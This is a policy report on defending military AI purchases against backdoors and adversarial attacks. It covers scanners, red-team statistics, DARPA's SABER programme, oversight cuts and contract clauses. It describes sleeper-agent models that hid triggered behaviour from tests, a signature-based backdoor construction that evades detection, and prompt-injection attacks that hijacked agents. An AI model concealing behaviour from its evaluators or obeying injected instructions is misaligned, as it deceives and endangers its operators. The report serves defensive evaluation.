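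Results were worse for language models. On a leaderboard captured around the end of 2024, the top-scoring entry left triggers working 66% of the time on average. Another entry cut this to about 41%, but its models scored only 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, no better than guessing. The top entry's models scored 58%.

NIST could measure what remained because it had planted the triggers. A buyer who doesn't know the triggers can't do that, and may remove one backdoor while missing another. Reese and colleagues also describe the Sleeper Agents experiment, in which researchers tried to train hidden behaviour out of language models using inputs that provoked it. Some models instead learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they kept the behaviour but stopped showing it in tests.

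Inspecting the model's internals is not conclusive either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while suppressing certain other features stopped it. An engineer who deletes the part of a model that responds most clearly to a trigger may therefore leave the harmful behaviour intact. If the model had no backdoor to begin with, the deletion reduces its accuracy without any benefit.

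### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

There is also a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker can build some backdoors that no feasible amount of computing will reveal. Their first construction uses a digital signature, like the ones that protect model files. In simplified form, the attacker splits each input x into a main part x₁ and a small part x₂, and replaces the model f with

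f′(x) = a* if x₂ is a valid signature of x₁; otherwise f′(x) = f(x)

The backdoored model f′ switches to the attacker's chosen answer, a*, only when an input carries a valid signature, which only someone with the private key can produce. A tester who sends millions of ordinary queries will therefore see the same answers from f′ as from the original model f. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signature efficiently, an assumption most secure communication also relies on. An inspector with white-box access might still notice the signature check.

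The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. The attacker uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the training program draws. This result covers only models that learn over random features, so it does not extend directly to modern object detectors or language models.

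Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the paper's proof rules out a scanner that is guaranteed to find every backdoor, which matters to anyone writing an acceptance test. Its conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under those assumptions is too sweeping as practical guidance, because TrojAI's teams found many backdoors. The signature trick would also be hard to use against a drone's camera, since x₂ has to match exactly and the enemy controls only the scene. A document sent to the report assistant, however, can carry an exact string of characters.

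Researchers have replied in two ways. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) separates these constructions, as its title indicates, from backdoors planted through training data. The separation is plausible, because someone who only plants web pages cannot write a signature check into the model and has to rely on a pattern that ordinary training will pick up. Goldwasser and other colleagues proposed in 2025 to remove backdoors without detecting them. A simple case shows how this could work. If the right answer is known to be a linear function of the input with no constant term, the user can pick a large random r and calculate

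f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The model never receives x by itself, so a trigger in x no longer reaches it intact. No such formula is known for distinguishing a launcher from a lorry.

### Scanners for language models

Most scanners for language models search for a fixed string of words or a fixed response. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token triggers, so scanners cannot try them all.

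BAIT, the Purdue team's winning entry in TrojAI's language-model rounds, searches for the attacker's planted response instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer to a set of harmless prompts. If the model then continues with the same words almost regardless of the prompt, BAIT flags the sequence as a planted response. Across 125 models its average AUC was 0.98, against 0.61 for older methods. BAIT assumes that the attacker wants one particular sequence, so it could miss a backdoor that made the report assistant leave out a district, because the summary would be different each day.

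*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) searches for a sequence of tokens that, when placed before a prompt, makes the output as malicious as possible. This requires a program that can recognise malicious output. Such a program might catch bomb-making instructions, but it would probably miss a summary that leaves out one district.

Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, relies on language models memorising some of their training text. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its poisoned examples, looks for strings that recur, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and on its attention, the mechanism that weighs some words more heavily than others. It does not need to retrain the model or know the trigger or the response it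 causes in advance. In a test on six models that had learned to write insecure code, it recovered a working trigger from most but not all of them. It is aimed mainly at fixed triggers and may miss ones that vary or depend on context.

A later experiment, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), points to the same weakness. It used a model whose backdoor was triggered by an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Of 512 passages the model wrote freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that passage would not have activated it. The researchers tested only the sampling step, with short passages and a single backdoor, and they were proposing a rival method. Still, one loosely related passage gives a scanner that looks for recurring strings little to work with.

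Attackers can use triggers other than a fixed string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier attacks that split the trigger across several short strings in a conversation, or used fine-tuning itself as the trigger. A contractor could scan a downloaded model, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on military reports.

A buyer with white-box access can also monitor the model's internal signals while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which a simple classifier used these signals to detect that hidden behaviour was about to start, with an AUC above 0.99 and without needing to know the trigger. However, researchers had built the models for this purpose, and an attacker who knew about the classifier could train a backdoor to avoid it.

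### What black-box access still allows

A military that uses a model through an API cannot analyse its weights, follow gradients or monitor internal signals. It can still use BAIT if the API shows the probabilities of output tokens and lets the tester choose how an answer begins. The tests of BAIT included three closed OpenAI models, which its developers had fine-tuned through the company's API. Vendors have reason to withhold these probabilities, which also help people copy the model, but doing so can remove one of the buyer's few means of inspection.

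Other checks examine each input as it arrives. One method, STRIP, blends a suspect image with several unrelated ones and measures how much the model's outputs vary. The label usually changes from one mixture to the next. If it stays the same, a trigger may be overriding the rest of the picture. STRIP needs only the model's outputs, but it requires several extra queries per image and may miss a trigger that works only on launchers, because blending obscures the launcher too. Blurring an image before the model processes it can also weaken a finely detailed trigger, but it makes small vehicles somewhat harder to recognize.

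The buyer could also send the same inputs to a second vendor's model and have an analyst review the cases where the outputs differ. A trigger planted in one company's model is unlikely to work in another's. Using a second model roughly doubles the running cost, and even two unpoisoned models will often differ on what a blurred vehicle is or what the main point of a report is. The comparison also offers little protection if both vendors trained on the same poisoned web pages.

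## Testing the system under attack before it is fielded

A backdoor scan examines only the model, so a buyer needs a red-team test to find out whether the finished system can withstand an enemy. In this test, people or programs play the attacker. The organisers first have to decide what kind of attacker to imitate.

### Setting up the test

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft published for comment in November, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and test organisers can do the same. For the vehicle detector, the goal might be to move a launcher past a drone without triggering an alert. Capabilities are the team's time, money and people, and what it is allowed to touch. Its knowledge could range from knowing only that drones are looking for launchers to having a full copy of the detector's weights. Testing both with and without the weights is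 worthwhile, because an enemy might recover a drone and get the weights from it.

The red team should attack the whole system. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages a testing programme at DARPA, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers have focused too much on the model and too little on sensors, data links and the training pipeline. A test of the language model alone would have missed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. Engineers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests commercial AI, found them when they attacked the product in 2025. By OpenAI's account, these were ordinary software flaws that the product's other protections seemed to make harmless, but when the engineers combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, they could take over the session about half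 the time.

For the detector, this means flying the real drone at its usual height and sending the video over its usual radio link, since compression can blur an attacker's pattern or a genuine launcher. For the report assistant, it means testing with its real search function, standing instructions and permissions. The table outlines a test for each, with illustrative figures.

| | Vehicle detector | Report assistant |
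|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Move a launcher through the area without an alert | Keep one district's events out of the morning summary |
| Knowledge | The public base model in round one, the detector's weights in round two | The public version of the language model and a guess at the assistant's instructions |
| Budget | Three people, four weeks, $10,000 for paint, panels and netting | Two people, two weeks, 50 planted documents |
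| What the team may touch | The launcher and the ground around it | Public news pages that the assistant searches |
| One trial | One flight over the disguised launcher | One simulated night of reports, with one planted document |
| Failure | No alert reaches the analyst during the flight | The summary omits an event that two officers had marked as essential |
| Pass mark | No failures in 59 flights | No failures in 300 nights |

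Both tests need controls. The drone should also fly over the launcher when it is undisguised, in case haze is causing the misses, and when it is covered in a random pattern, because that alone can lower a detector's score. The assistant should also summarise the same reports without the planted document, because it may omit events even then. Its answers vary from run to run, so if an injected instruction works 10% of the time, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it. The testers would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

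### What a clean result proves

Write p for the chance that the system fails in one trial. As with the 21 pairs of decal photographs, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence after n clean trials is the p at which such a run would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The assistant's 300 clean nights support a bound of 1%, and the detector's 59 clean flights support a bound of 5%. A bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean trials.

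A rule that allows no failures can reject good systems. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% would fail the 300-night test about 26% of the time. If the buyer allows one failure and lengthens the test to about 474 nights, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 1%, but the same assistant would pass 92% of the time.

The buyer has to fix the pass mark before the test and count every run. An assistant that fails on 1% of nights has a 5% chance of passing the 300-night test. If the contractor can adjust it and try again after each failure, it has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts, even if the adjustments don't improve it.

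The formula also assumes independent trials, and frames from the same flight share the same light, angle and launcher. If each flight supplies m frames and the correlation between their results is ρ, then n frames are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 300 frames from ten flights and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about 19, and the bound rises from 1% to about 15%. The detector's test therefore counts flights.

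### Why an attacker can still succeed

These bounds apply only to inputs chosen in the same way as the test inputs. Suppose a particular sequence of three tokens activates a backdoor in the assistant, and its model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible sequences, so testers trying random ones at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years on average to hit the trigger. A million trials without a failure would support an upper bound of 0.0003% on the failure rate for random sequences, but the person who planted the trigger could activate the backdoor on the first attempt.

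The same problem arises with attackers who have no backdoor but adapt to the system. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, published tests in which an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read material containing planted instructions. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best of the new attacks a red team wrote for this model succeeded 81% of the time. A buyer who had relied on the existing attacks would have badly underestimated the risk. In a separate test, trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

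A clean red-team result is more useful when reported with the effort behind it, for example that three people with four weeks and the detector's weights found no disguise that worked. How reassuring that result is depends on the team's skill, which the buyer can check by secretly planting flaws in a test copy. If the team finds six of ten, its true detection rate for flaws of that kind is probably between 26% and 88%. Although that range is wide, the check is still useful, because a clean report from a team that finds none of the ten gives little assurance about such flaws.

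### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA is trying to work out how to run such tests in the field through its programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). The *SABER* programme page says that the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". Most published attacks come from laboratories, where researchers control the input and often have the model's weights. DARPA's 2025 call for proposals, published under the same title as the programme, treats the success rates of these attacks as an upper bound that attacks may not reach in practice.

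A government team plays the attacker, using tools that contractors build. It may use physical objects, adversarial examples, hacking and electronic warfare, but it starts without passwords, model weights or preinstalled backdoors. In the first exercise, the team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle, which will probably have cameras, thermal sensors, satellite positioning, radar and a laser scanner. In the second, it tries to make drones with optical and thermal cameras fail their missions. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four week-long experiments. The first of these experiments uses only existing tools, to set a baseline.

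The team must attack the vehicle through its AI. It may change the model's weights to misdirect the vehicle, but taking direct control of the steering is out of scope. One attack DARPA suggests is poisoning the retraining data so that the vehicle performs badly in one environment but still performs well on test ranges. The poisoned vehicle would pass an acceptance test held only on those ranges.

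DARPA scores the attackers with this formula, in which a, b and c set the importance of each term:

score = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1. DARPA wants the score to rise 40% above the baseline by the ninth month of each exercise.

Suppose a, b and c are each one third, and the baseline attack leaves the vehicle at 80% of its normal speed (P = 0.8), with T and C both at 0.5. The score is 1.67, and the target is 2.33. The red team could reach the target either by slowing the vehicle to 29% of its normal speed or by leaving its speed at 80% and cutting T and C to 0.24 each. Either result is progress for the red team, but a commander deciding whether to use the vehicle would need to see P separately.

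No results from SABER appear to be public, and the full results may never be, because some of the work may be classified as secret. The award notice for BAE Systems, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), is dated 1 February 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) puts that contract at $3.9 million. The procurement site BidPulsar lists a $4.7 million contract for Lockheed Martin with the same date, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a $4 million contract in May. If the 24-month schedule began in February, the ground-vehicle exercise started around June 2026, and the drone exercise will end around November 2027.

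### Government tests of language models

SABER focuses on models that classify or detect things and leaves out generative AI, so it is of little use to a buyer of the report assistant. The closest US defence example is a pilot that CDAO, the department's AI office, announced in January 2025. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three language models on two jobs, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions, and recorded over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. Involving future users is a good feature, but the count of findings doesn't show how often the models failed or how many of the findings would have harmed a patient.

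In a September 2025 evaluation by CAISI, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. CAISI is a US agency with an interest in that comparison, but the direction of the result is plausible given the wide differences between models in the public prompt-injection competition described earlier. Neither evaluation covered a model connected to a military's own documents and search function.

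According to ExecutiveBiz's *CTC, West Point's RRC Partner on AI Security Assessment Tool*, a contractor and a research centre at the US Military Academy are building software that tries to extract, or steal, a model to find out which designs and training methods leak most. The article gives no test results.

### Who does the testing

A vendor knows its own model best and can repair the flaws it finds, but it wants the sale and sees only its own component. The contractor who assembles the report assistant can test the model together with the search function and permissions, though a failed test may delay the contractor's payment. An independent body has less reason to want the system to pass. It needs engineers and access to the system, and it will make more progress if the vendor first hands over its own test results.

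In the United States, the main independent check is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The armed services run most trials themselves, while DOT&E approves the plans, assesses the results and reports to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Military Times (2025) put its previous staff at 94, including 82 civilians, which makes the civilian cut 63%. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, gives an earlier figure of 126 authorised civilian posts, including empty ones, which makes the cut 76%.

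The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173, Scanlon reports. The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) refers to several factors behind the drop, so staffing may not explain all of it. The auditors also found that remaining staff had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

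Many AI purchases could have missed this check even before the cuts. US law requires operational testing under DOT&E's oversight for major programmes, and the office largely chooses which others to oversee. Scanlon says it oversees 15 of the about 110 programmes on the department's fast route for prototypes and quick fielding. GAO asks whether these programmes need an explicit oversight requirement. The 2025 awards for large language models may also fall outside the legal requirement. The department's notice describes OpenAI's award as a prototype agreement, and its $200 million ceiling is well below the cost of a major programme.

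The department's AI oversight office is also short of staff. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. The article also reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April, and that a council meant to share good practice among the department's components did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

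### The case for speed

Hegseth's memorandum *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025) says that an internal review found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. Delay does harm forces, because they keep using older equipment while they wait. This is a particular problem for AI because a vendor may replace a model before a year-long test of it ends.

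That is a reason to test quickly and often, which requires enough testers to retest each new version. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), the department had itself called modern testing crucial to fielding equipment faster. There is no public case of the cuts letting a compromised AI system into service, though an office with fewer staff is also less likely to document one.

Outsiders can now see less of what DOT&E finds. In August 2026, Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* reported that DOT&E had taken its reports off its public website, including some that had been there for years. Reading them now requires a Defense Department identity card, so military buyers who have one still have access, but most allied governments and independent researchers probably do not. An official said that adversaries could use AI to compile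 profiles of US weaknesses from the reports. That concern is fair for unfixed flaws, but it is a weaker reason to withdraw old reports that adversaries have had years to copy. Two members of Congress have demanded an explanation, and critics see an attempt to avoid scrutiny.

### Which changes should reopen the tests

A test result applies to one version of a system in one setting. The table lists changes after which the buyer should repeat at least part of the test.

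| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Any of the weights may differ, and so may the training data | The full red-team test and the backdoor scan |
| Fine-tuning | New examples may be poisoned or weaken earlier safety training | The scan, the known attacks and a shorter round of new ones |
| New data source | An adversary may be able to write to it | Tests in which the attacker controls that source |
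| New tool or permission for the assistant | An injected instruction can do more harm | Prompt-injection tests that try to misuse it |
| New camera or flying height, or rounding the weights to fit a smaller computer | Different patterns may fool the detector | Test flights, with and without disguises |

Repeating every test in full for each update would be slow, so the buyer can keep a library of attacks that have worked before and run them automatically. An update that withstands all of them may still fail against new attacks, particularly if the vendor trained it on the library. Similarly, a test dataset from the department is no longer a valid test once the vendor has trained on it. The buyer should therefore keep some attacks that no vendor has seen.

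A buyer that runs the model on a classified network can hold back an update until the tests finish, but a buyer that uses the vendor's API often can't, because the vendor may change the model without notice. Asking the model the same questions every night would reveal some of these changes, though a small change may not affect any of the answers.

### Monitoring and fallback

Tests cannot cover a trigger that nobody guessed or a disguise that the enemy invents later, so the buyer also needs to watch the system in use. A launcher that the detector misses produces no alert, so someone has to examine frames in which the detector found nothing. If one such frame in 10,000 contains a launcher and an analyst checks 100 at random each day, the analyst will need about 69 days for an even chance of finding one. Checking places where other intelligence suggests activity would be faster.

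The assistant's omissions are easier to catch. A program with no AI in it can count the reports from each district and warn the officer when the summary leaves out a district that sent several. It would not detect a summary that mentions the district but omits the one report that mattered, so officers still need to spot-check summaries.

RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a study for the UK Foreign Office, warns that ordinary malfunctions and deliberate attacks are hard to tell apart, so a government could wrongly blame an adversary. Saving each input along with the exact version of the model and its settings would let investigators replay a failure. If the previous version handles the same image correctly, the update is the most likely cause. If both versions fail, the launcher's disguise or a flaw in the base model they share is more likely.

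RAND also recommends recovery plans and fallback options. Restoring the previous version of the model is quickest, but it does not help if both versions have the same backdoor. Units also need to be able to work without the system, and someone on duty needs the authority to switch it off. Suppose the assistant normally summarises 400 reports a night and a person needs three minutes for each. Five officers could do the work in four hours. If the unit has cut its night staff to two because the assistant was doing the reading, they would need ten hours, and the summary would not be ready for the morning briefing.

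## What contracts and procurement rules can require

Many of the checks described so far need the vendor's cooperation, for example to provide records of the training data, give testers access or warn the buyer before an update. A US vendor has to cooperate only as far as a law, a regulation or its contract requires, and most recent American rules on AI security are still guidance or proposals.

### What binds a US vendor now

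An AI vendor already has to follow the ordinary rules of defence contracting, including those on cybersecurity, export controls and supply chains. The False Claims Act is the most relevant to what a vendor tells the buyer about its model. It lets the government recover money from contractors that knowingly submit false claims for payment. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) warns that a contractor could be sued under the act for misrepresenting the origin or quality of its training data, or for hiding known reliability problems. A written statement about data sources therefore carries some legal weight. But the act does little when a vendor honestly doesn't know where its data came from, since a vendor that admits it cannot trace all its web text has made no false claim.

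The department's advice on AI security is largely optional. Its AI cybersecurity tailoring guide describes its contents as "tailoring guidance and best practices" (DoD, 2025). Tailoring means choosing security measures from a standard catalogue to suit a particular system. The guide warns buyers about poisoned datasets, compromised hardware and commercial products, and weak security at cloud companies or vendors. It advises them to write security standards into contracts, collect documents on the origin and reliability of data, and review a supplier again whenever it releases new functions.

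Older policies already require some of what the guide describes. An official must authorise every system before use, and the department's organisations must hold suppliers to their own security standards. An official can still authorise a system with serious unresolved flaws, as long as the paperwork records the reason and the remaining risk.

Guidance becomes binding when another rule requires compliance with it. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, on AI tools that help write the department's proprietary software. The department's organisations may use only tools that meet the tailoring guide's cybersecurity requirements. The vendor must guarantee by contract that it will not share the government's data and prompts or train outside models on them, and must let designated officials audit how the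 tool is used. These strong terms apply to coding tools and would not cover the vehicle detector or the report assistant.

Defense Department contract templates dated 20 October 2026 help buyers enforce an executive order on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in language models. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, buyers may ask for information on training, evaluations and safeguards, and a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect output. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) adds that a vendor using another company's model may have to disclose its standing instructions, fine-tuning and filters. A security tester would want the same documents. However, the White House memorandum behind the templates does not apply to national security systems,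 where the department may need those documents most.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, has the contract clause that comes closest to covering AI security. The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that since 19 October 2026 the clause has required contractors to give notice of model changes and security incidents, and to pass certain duties on to their subcontractors. It covers GSA purchases of language models that receive or produce government data. The Department of Defense would have to write similar terms into its own contracts to get the same protection.

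### Section 1513 and the next defence act

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, Congress's annual defence policy law, orders the department to create a security framework for the AI it acquires, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) explains. The framework must address data poisoning, adversarial tampering and accidental exposure of data. It covers weights and source code as well as the data, methods and software used to develop a model, so for the vehicle detector it would include the training images. It also covers companies that only store or host a model for the department.

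The section requires the department to write the framework and then add it to DFARS, its procurement regulation, and to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses contractors that handle certain regulated data, rather than imposing security measures on vendors directly. Before changing the regulation, the department must weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slower AI development.

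Congress set no deadline for any of this, although it asked for a status update by 16 June 2026. As of November 2026, the department does not appear to have publicly announced that it has issued the framework. CMMC began with the act for fiscal 2020 and was not final until autumn 2025. A similar delay would put the new requirements into contracts around 2031, but building on an existing scheme should save some time.

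Section 1533 of the same act covers model assessment. WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a department-wide assessment framework, due by June 2027, with performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. A programme that buys a model before then has to set its own.

The act for fiscal 2027 is not yet law. The version that the House of Representatives passed on 22 July 2026 includes a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. This could help one unit learn about a flaw that another had found in the same model. The Senate armed services committee's version would standardise the department's security authorisation process and set up a department-wide system for deploying AI agents, according to MeriTalk's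 *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. A vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed in July. In mid-November, Senator Tim Kaine still predicted that Congress would settle the act and defence spending at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

A separate proposal would require companies with defence contracts above $5 million to disclose foreign ownership and influence. It generally exempts commercial products, according to National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026), so many AI vendors might not have to comply.

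### Whether buyers know what to ask for

Until the new framework arrives, a lot depends on the programme office, the team that manages a purchase. Lugo and Davis, of Purdue University, examined how much help such a team gets from the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main process for buying software. They invented two programmes and followed each through the planning phase. One was for an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was for conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. They compared the two to separate gaps specific to AI from vagueness that affects all software.

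They looked at five concerns in each programme and rated the policy documents on a three-step scale:

- **Explicit:** the documents contain a direct requirement, a named responsibility or a trigger for a decision.
- **Partial:** the documents are relevant but too vague to apply consistently.
- **Absent:** the documents give no meaningful guidance.

The existing rules were generally adequate for the flight planner. For the targeting system, they explicitly covered only testing. They partially covered data governance, cybersecurity and traceability, lifecycle management and human oversight.

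The rules on data require a programme to plan how it will protect its datasets and secure the rights to use them. They don't clearly require it to record where its training data came from, set a quality threshold for labels or track versions of a dataset. An office buying the vehicle detector could follow all these rules and still have no record of the annotator who relabelled launchers as lorries.

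The traceability rules also don't require any document that links a fielded release to the data, training settings, weights and software that produced it. Without one, the office might be unable to tell whether a targeting failure was caused by poisoned data, a tampered model or an ordinary software exploit. It might also struggle to return to a version it knew was good.

The rules on upkeep cover monitoring and updates but set no threshold at which falling performance should lead to retraining or a new authorisation. Lugo and Davis warn that a programme office might therefore treat a major change to the model as a routine software update. They propose a compulsory data annex, written triggers for retraining and rollback, and a record linking each version of the data to the weights trained on it.

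The ratings are less certain than the gaps. One analyst did all the coding, and both programmes were imaginary. Lugo and Davis collected their documents in November 2025, before section 1513 became law, and their list of principal documents does not include the tailoring guide. Testing was rated explicit partly because of supplementary guidance, so the tailoring guide might have raised some of the other ratings. They also note that their findings may apply less to office tools such as GenAI.mil.

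### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601 on 29 September 2026 to make large AI contractors tell the department much more about their security. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) explains that the bill would cover companies that hold or seek AI contracts with the department worth at least $100 million in total. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from another company that spent that much. A contractor that built the report assistant on a leading commercial model could therefore be covered if its contracts were large enough, but a small company that sold the vehicle detector for $10 million would not be.

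The secretary of defense would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the detailed rules. Covered companies would report how they vet staff, control access to weights and prevent tampering, and would disclose known or suspected espionage, theft and sabotage. They would also report cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). At least every 90 days, the companies would have to certify that the information was still accurate.

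A company would have 72 hours to report an incident that posed an acute national security risk, such as the theft of model weights. Accounts differ on what the seven-day deadline covers. According to Vincent, a vendor would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour after discovering that the problem is material. According to The Vanguard USA, the secretary would have seven days to inform the armed services committees after receiving a 72-hour notice. The bill may well contain both deadlines.

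The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and there is no report of a vote. Banks argues that adversaries are trying to steal American AI and that the department needs enough information to stop insider threats. Published objections are hard to find so far. Vendors could reasonably object that a government file describing who has access to the weights of every leading model would attract spies. The reporting duties may also overlap with whatever the department writes under section 1513.

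More basically, the bill would make companies describe their security without setting a minimum standard, since its advice on insider threats is voluntary. The 72-hour period also starts only when the vendor discovers the incident. SolarWinds customers began receiving tampered updates in March 2020, but the attack was not discovered until that December, and a 72-hour rule would not have shortened those nine months.

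### Which clauses answer which attacks

A programme office can negotiate its own terms without waiting for Congress. The table shows what the main clauses would do and how much each relies on trusting the vendor.

| Clause | Attack it helps with | What the vendor can verify | What the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of data sources and base models | Poisoned data, an imitation base model | Its own fine-tuning data and the base model's hash, but not every page of web text | Signed records, if the contract requires them. Otherwise it has the vendor's word. |
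| Access for independent testers | Backdoors, adversarial examples, prompt injection | That testers received the same version it sells | The test results, and the version too if it holds the files |
| Notice before the model changes | A poisoned or tampered update | Its own changes, but not those of another company whose model it uses | Hashes, if it holds the files. With an API, it mostly has the vendor's word. |
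| Incident reports | Stolen weights, tampering by insiders, extraction | Only the incidents it has detected | Very little |
| Right to stop using a version and return to an earlier one | A backdoor or weakness found after delivery | That it has kept the earlier version | Both versions, if it holds them. With an API, the vendor has to make the switch. |
| No training on the buyer's data | Leaks of military data through later models | Its own storage and training records | Those records, if it has audit rights |

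The clause giving testers access is probably the most valuable of these, because it lets the buyer gather its own evidence. The contract should specify that testers get the weights for a backdoor scan and, for the report assistant, an interface that accepts thousands of automated prompts without the vendor blocking the account.

The notice clause needs a broad definition of change. If it covers only the weights, a contractor could replace the detector's adapter or its list of vehicle classes without telling the buyer. The notice period also has to be long enough for the buyer to repeat its tests. At four flights a day, the 59 flights in the earlier example would take 15 days, so a ten-day notice period would end before the tests did.

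The disclosure clause should require only what the vendor can know, such as when it collected its data, how it tested its filters and who labelled the fine-tuning images, rather than a promise that web text contains no poisoned data.

These clauses bind only the company that signs them. If the report assistant's contractor uses another company's language model under standard commercial terms, that company may have no duty to tell the contractor when the model is stolen or updated. The GSA clause holds contractors responsible even when they don't control the underlying model, which gives them a reason to negotiate better terms with its developer, but a small contractor may lack the bargaining power to get them.

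The right to stop using a model version is more useful if the buyer can exercise it on suspicion, because proving that the model contains a backdoor could take months and the vendor may dispute the result. A contract could let the buyer suspend a version immediately, without paying for the unused service, and determine fault later. Vendors would probably charge more for accepting that risk.

### The designation of Anthropic

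The best-known US case involving an AI vendor and "supply chain risk" is about which uses are permitted. According to lawyers and journalists, the court rulings are not based on evidence of poisoned data, a planted backdoor or stolen weights.

Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the department under a usage policy written for government customers. In September 2025 the department insisted on permission for "all lawful uses". In a court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Talks broke down, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors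 from using them in department work, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains.

According to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), the government argues that the restrictions could leave the department unsure how it may use Claude and could disable military systems during an operation. It says it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views. Anthropic argues that the designation was retaliation for its public statements on AI safety, that it had no proper chance to respond, and that Congress wrote the law to deal with hostile foreign actors.

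Courts have ruled differently under the two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside one designation because the law behind it requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She also found that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation whatever the motive.

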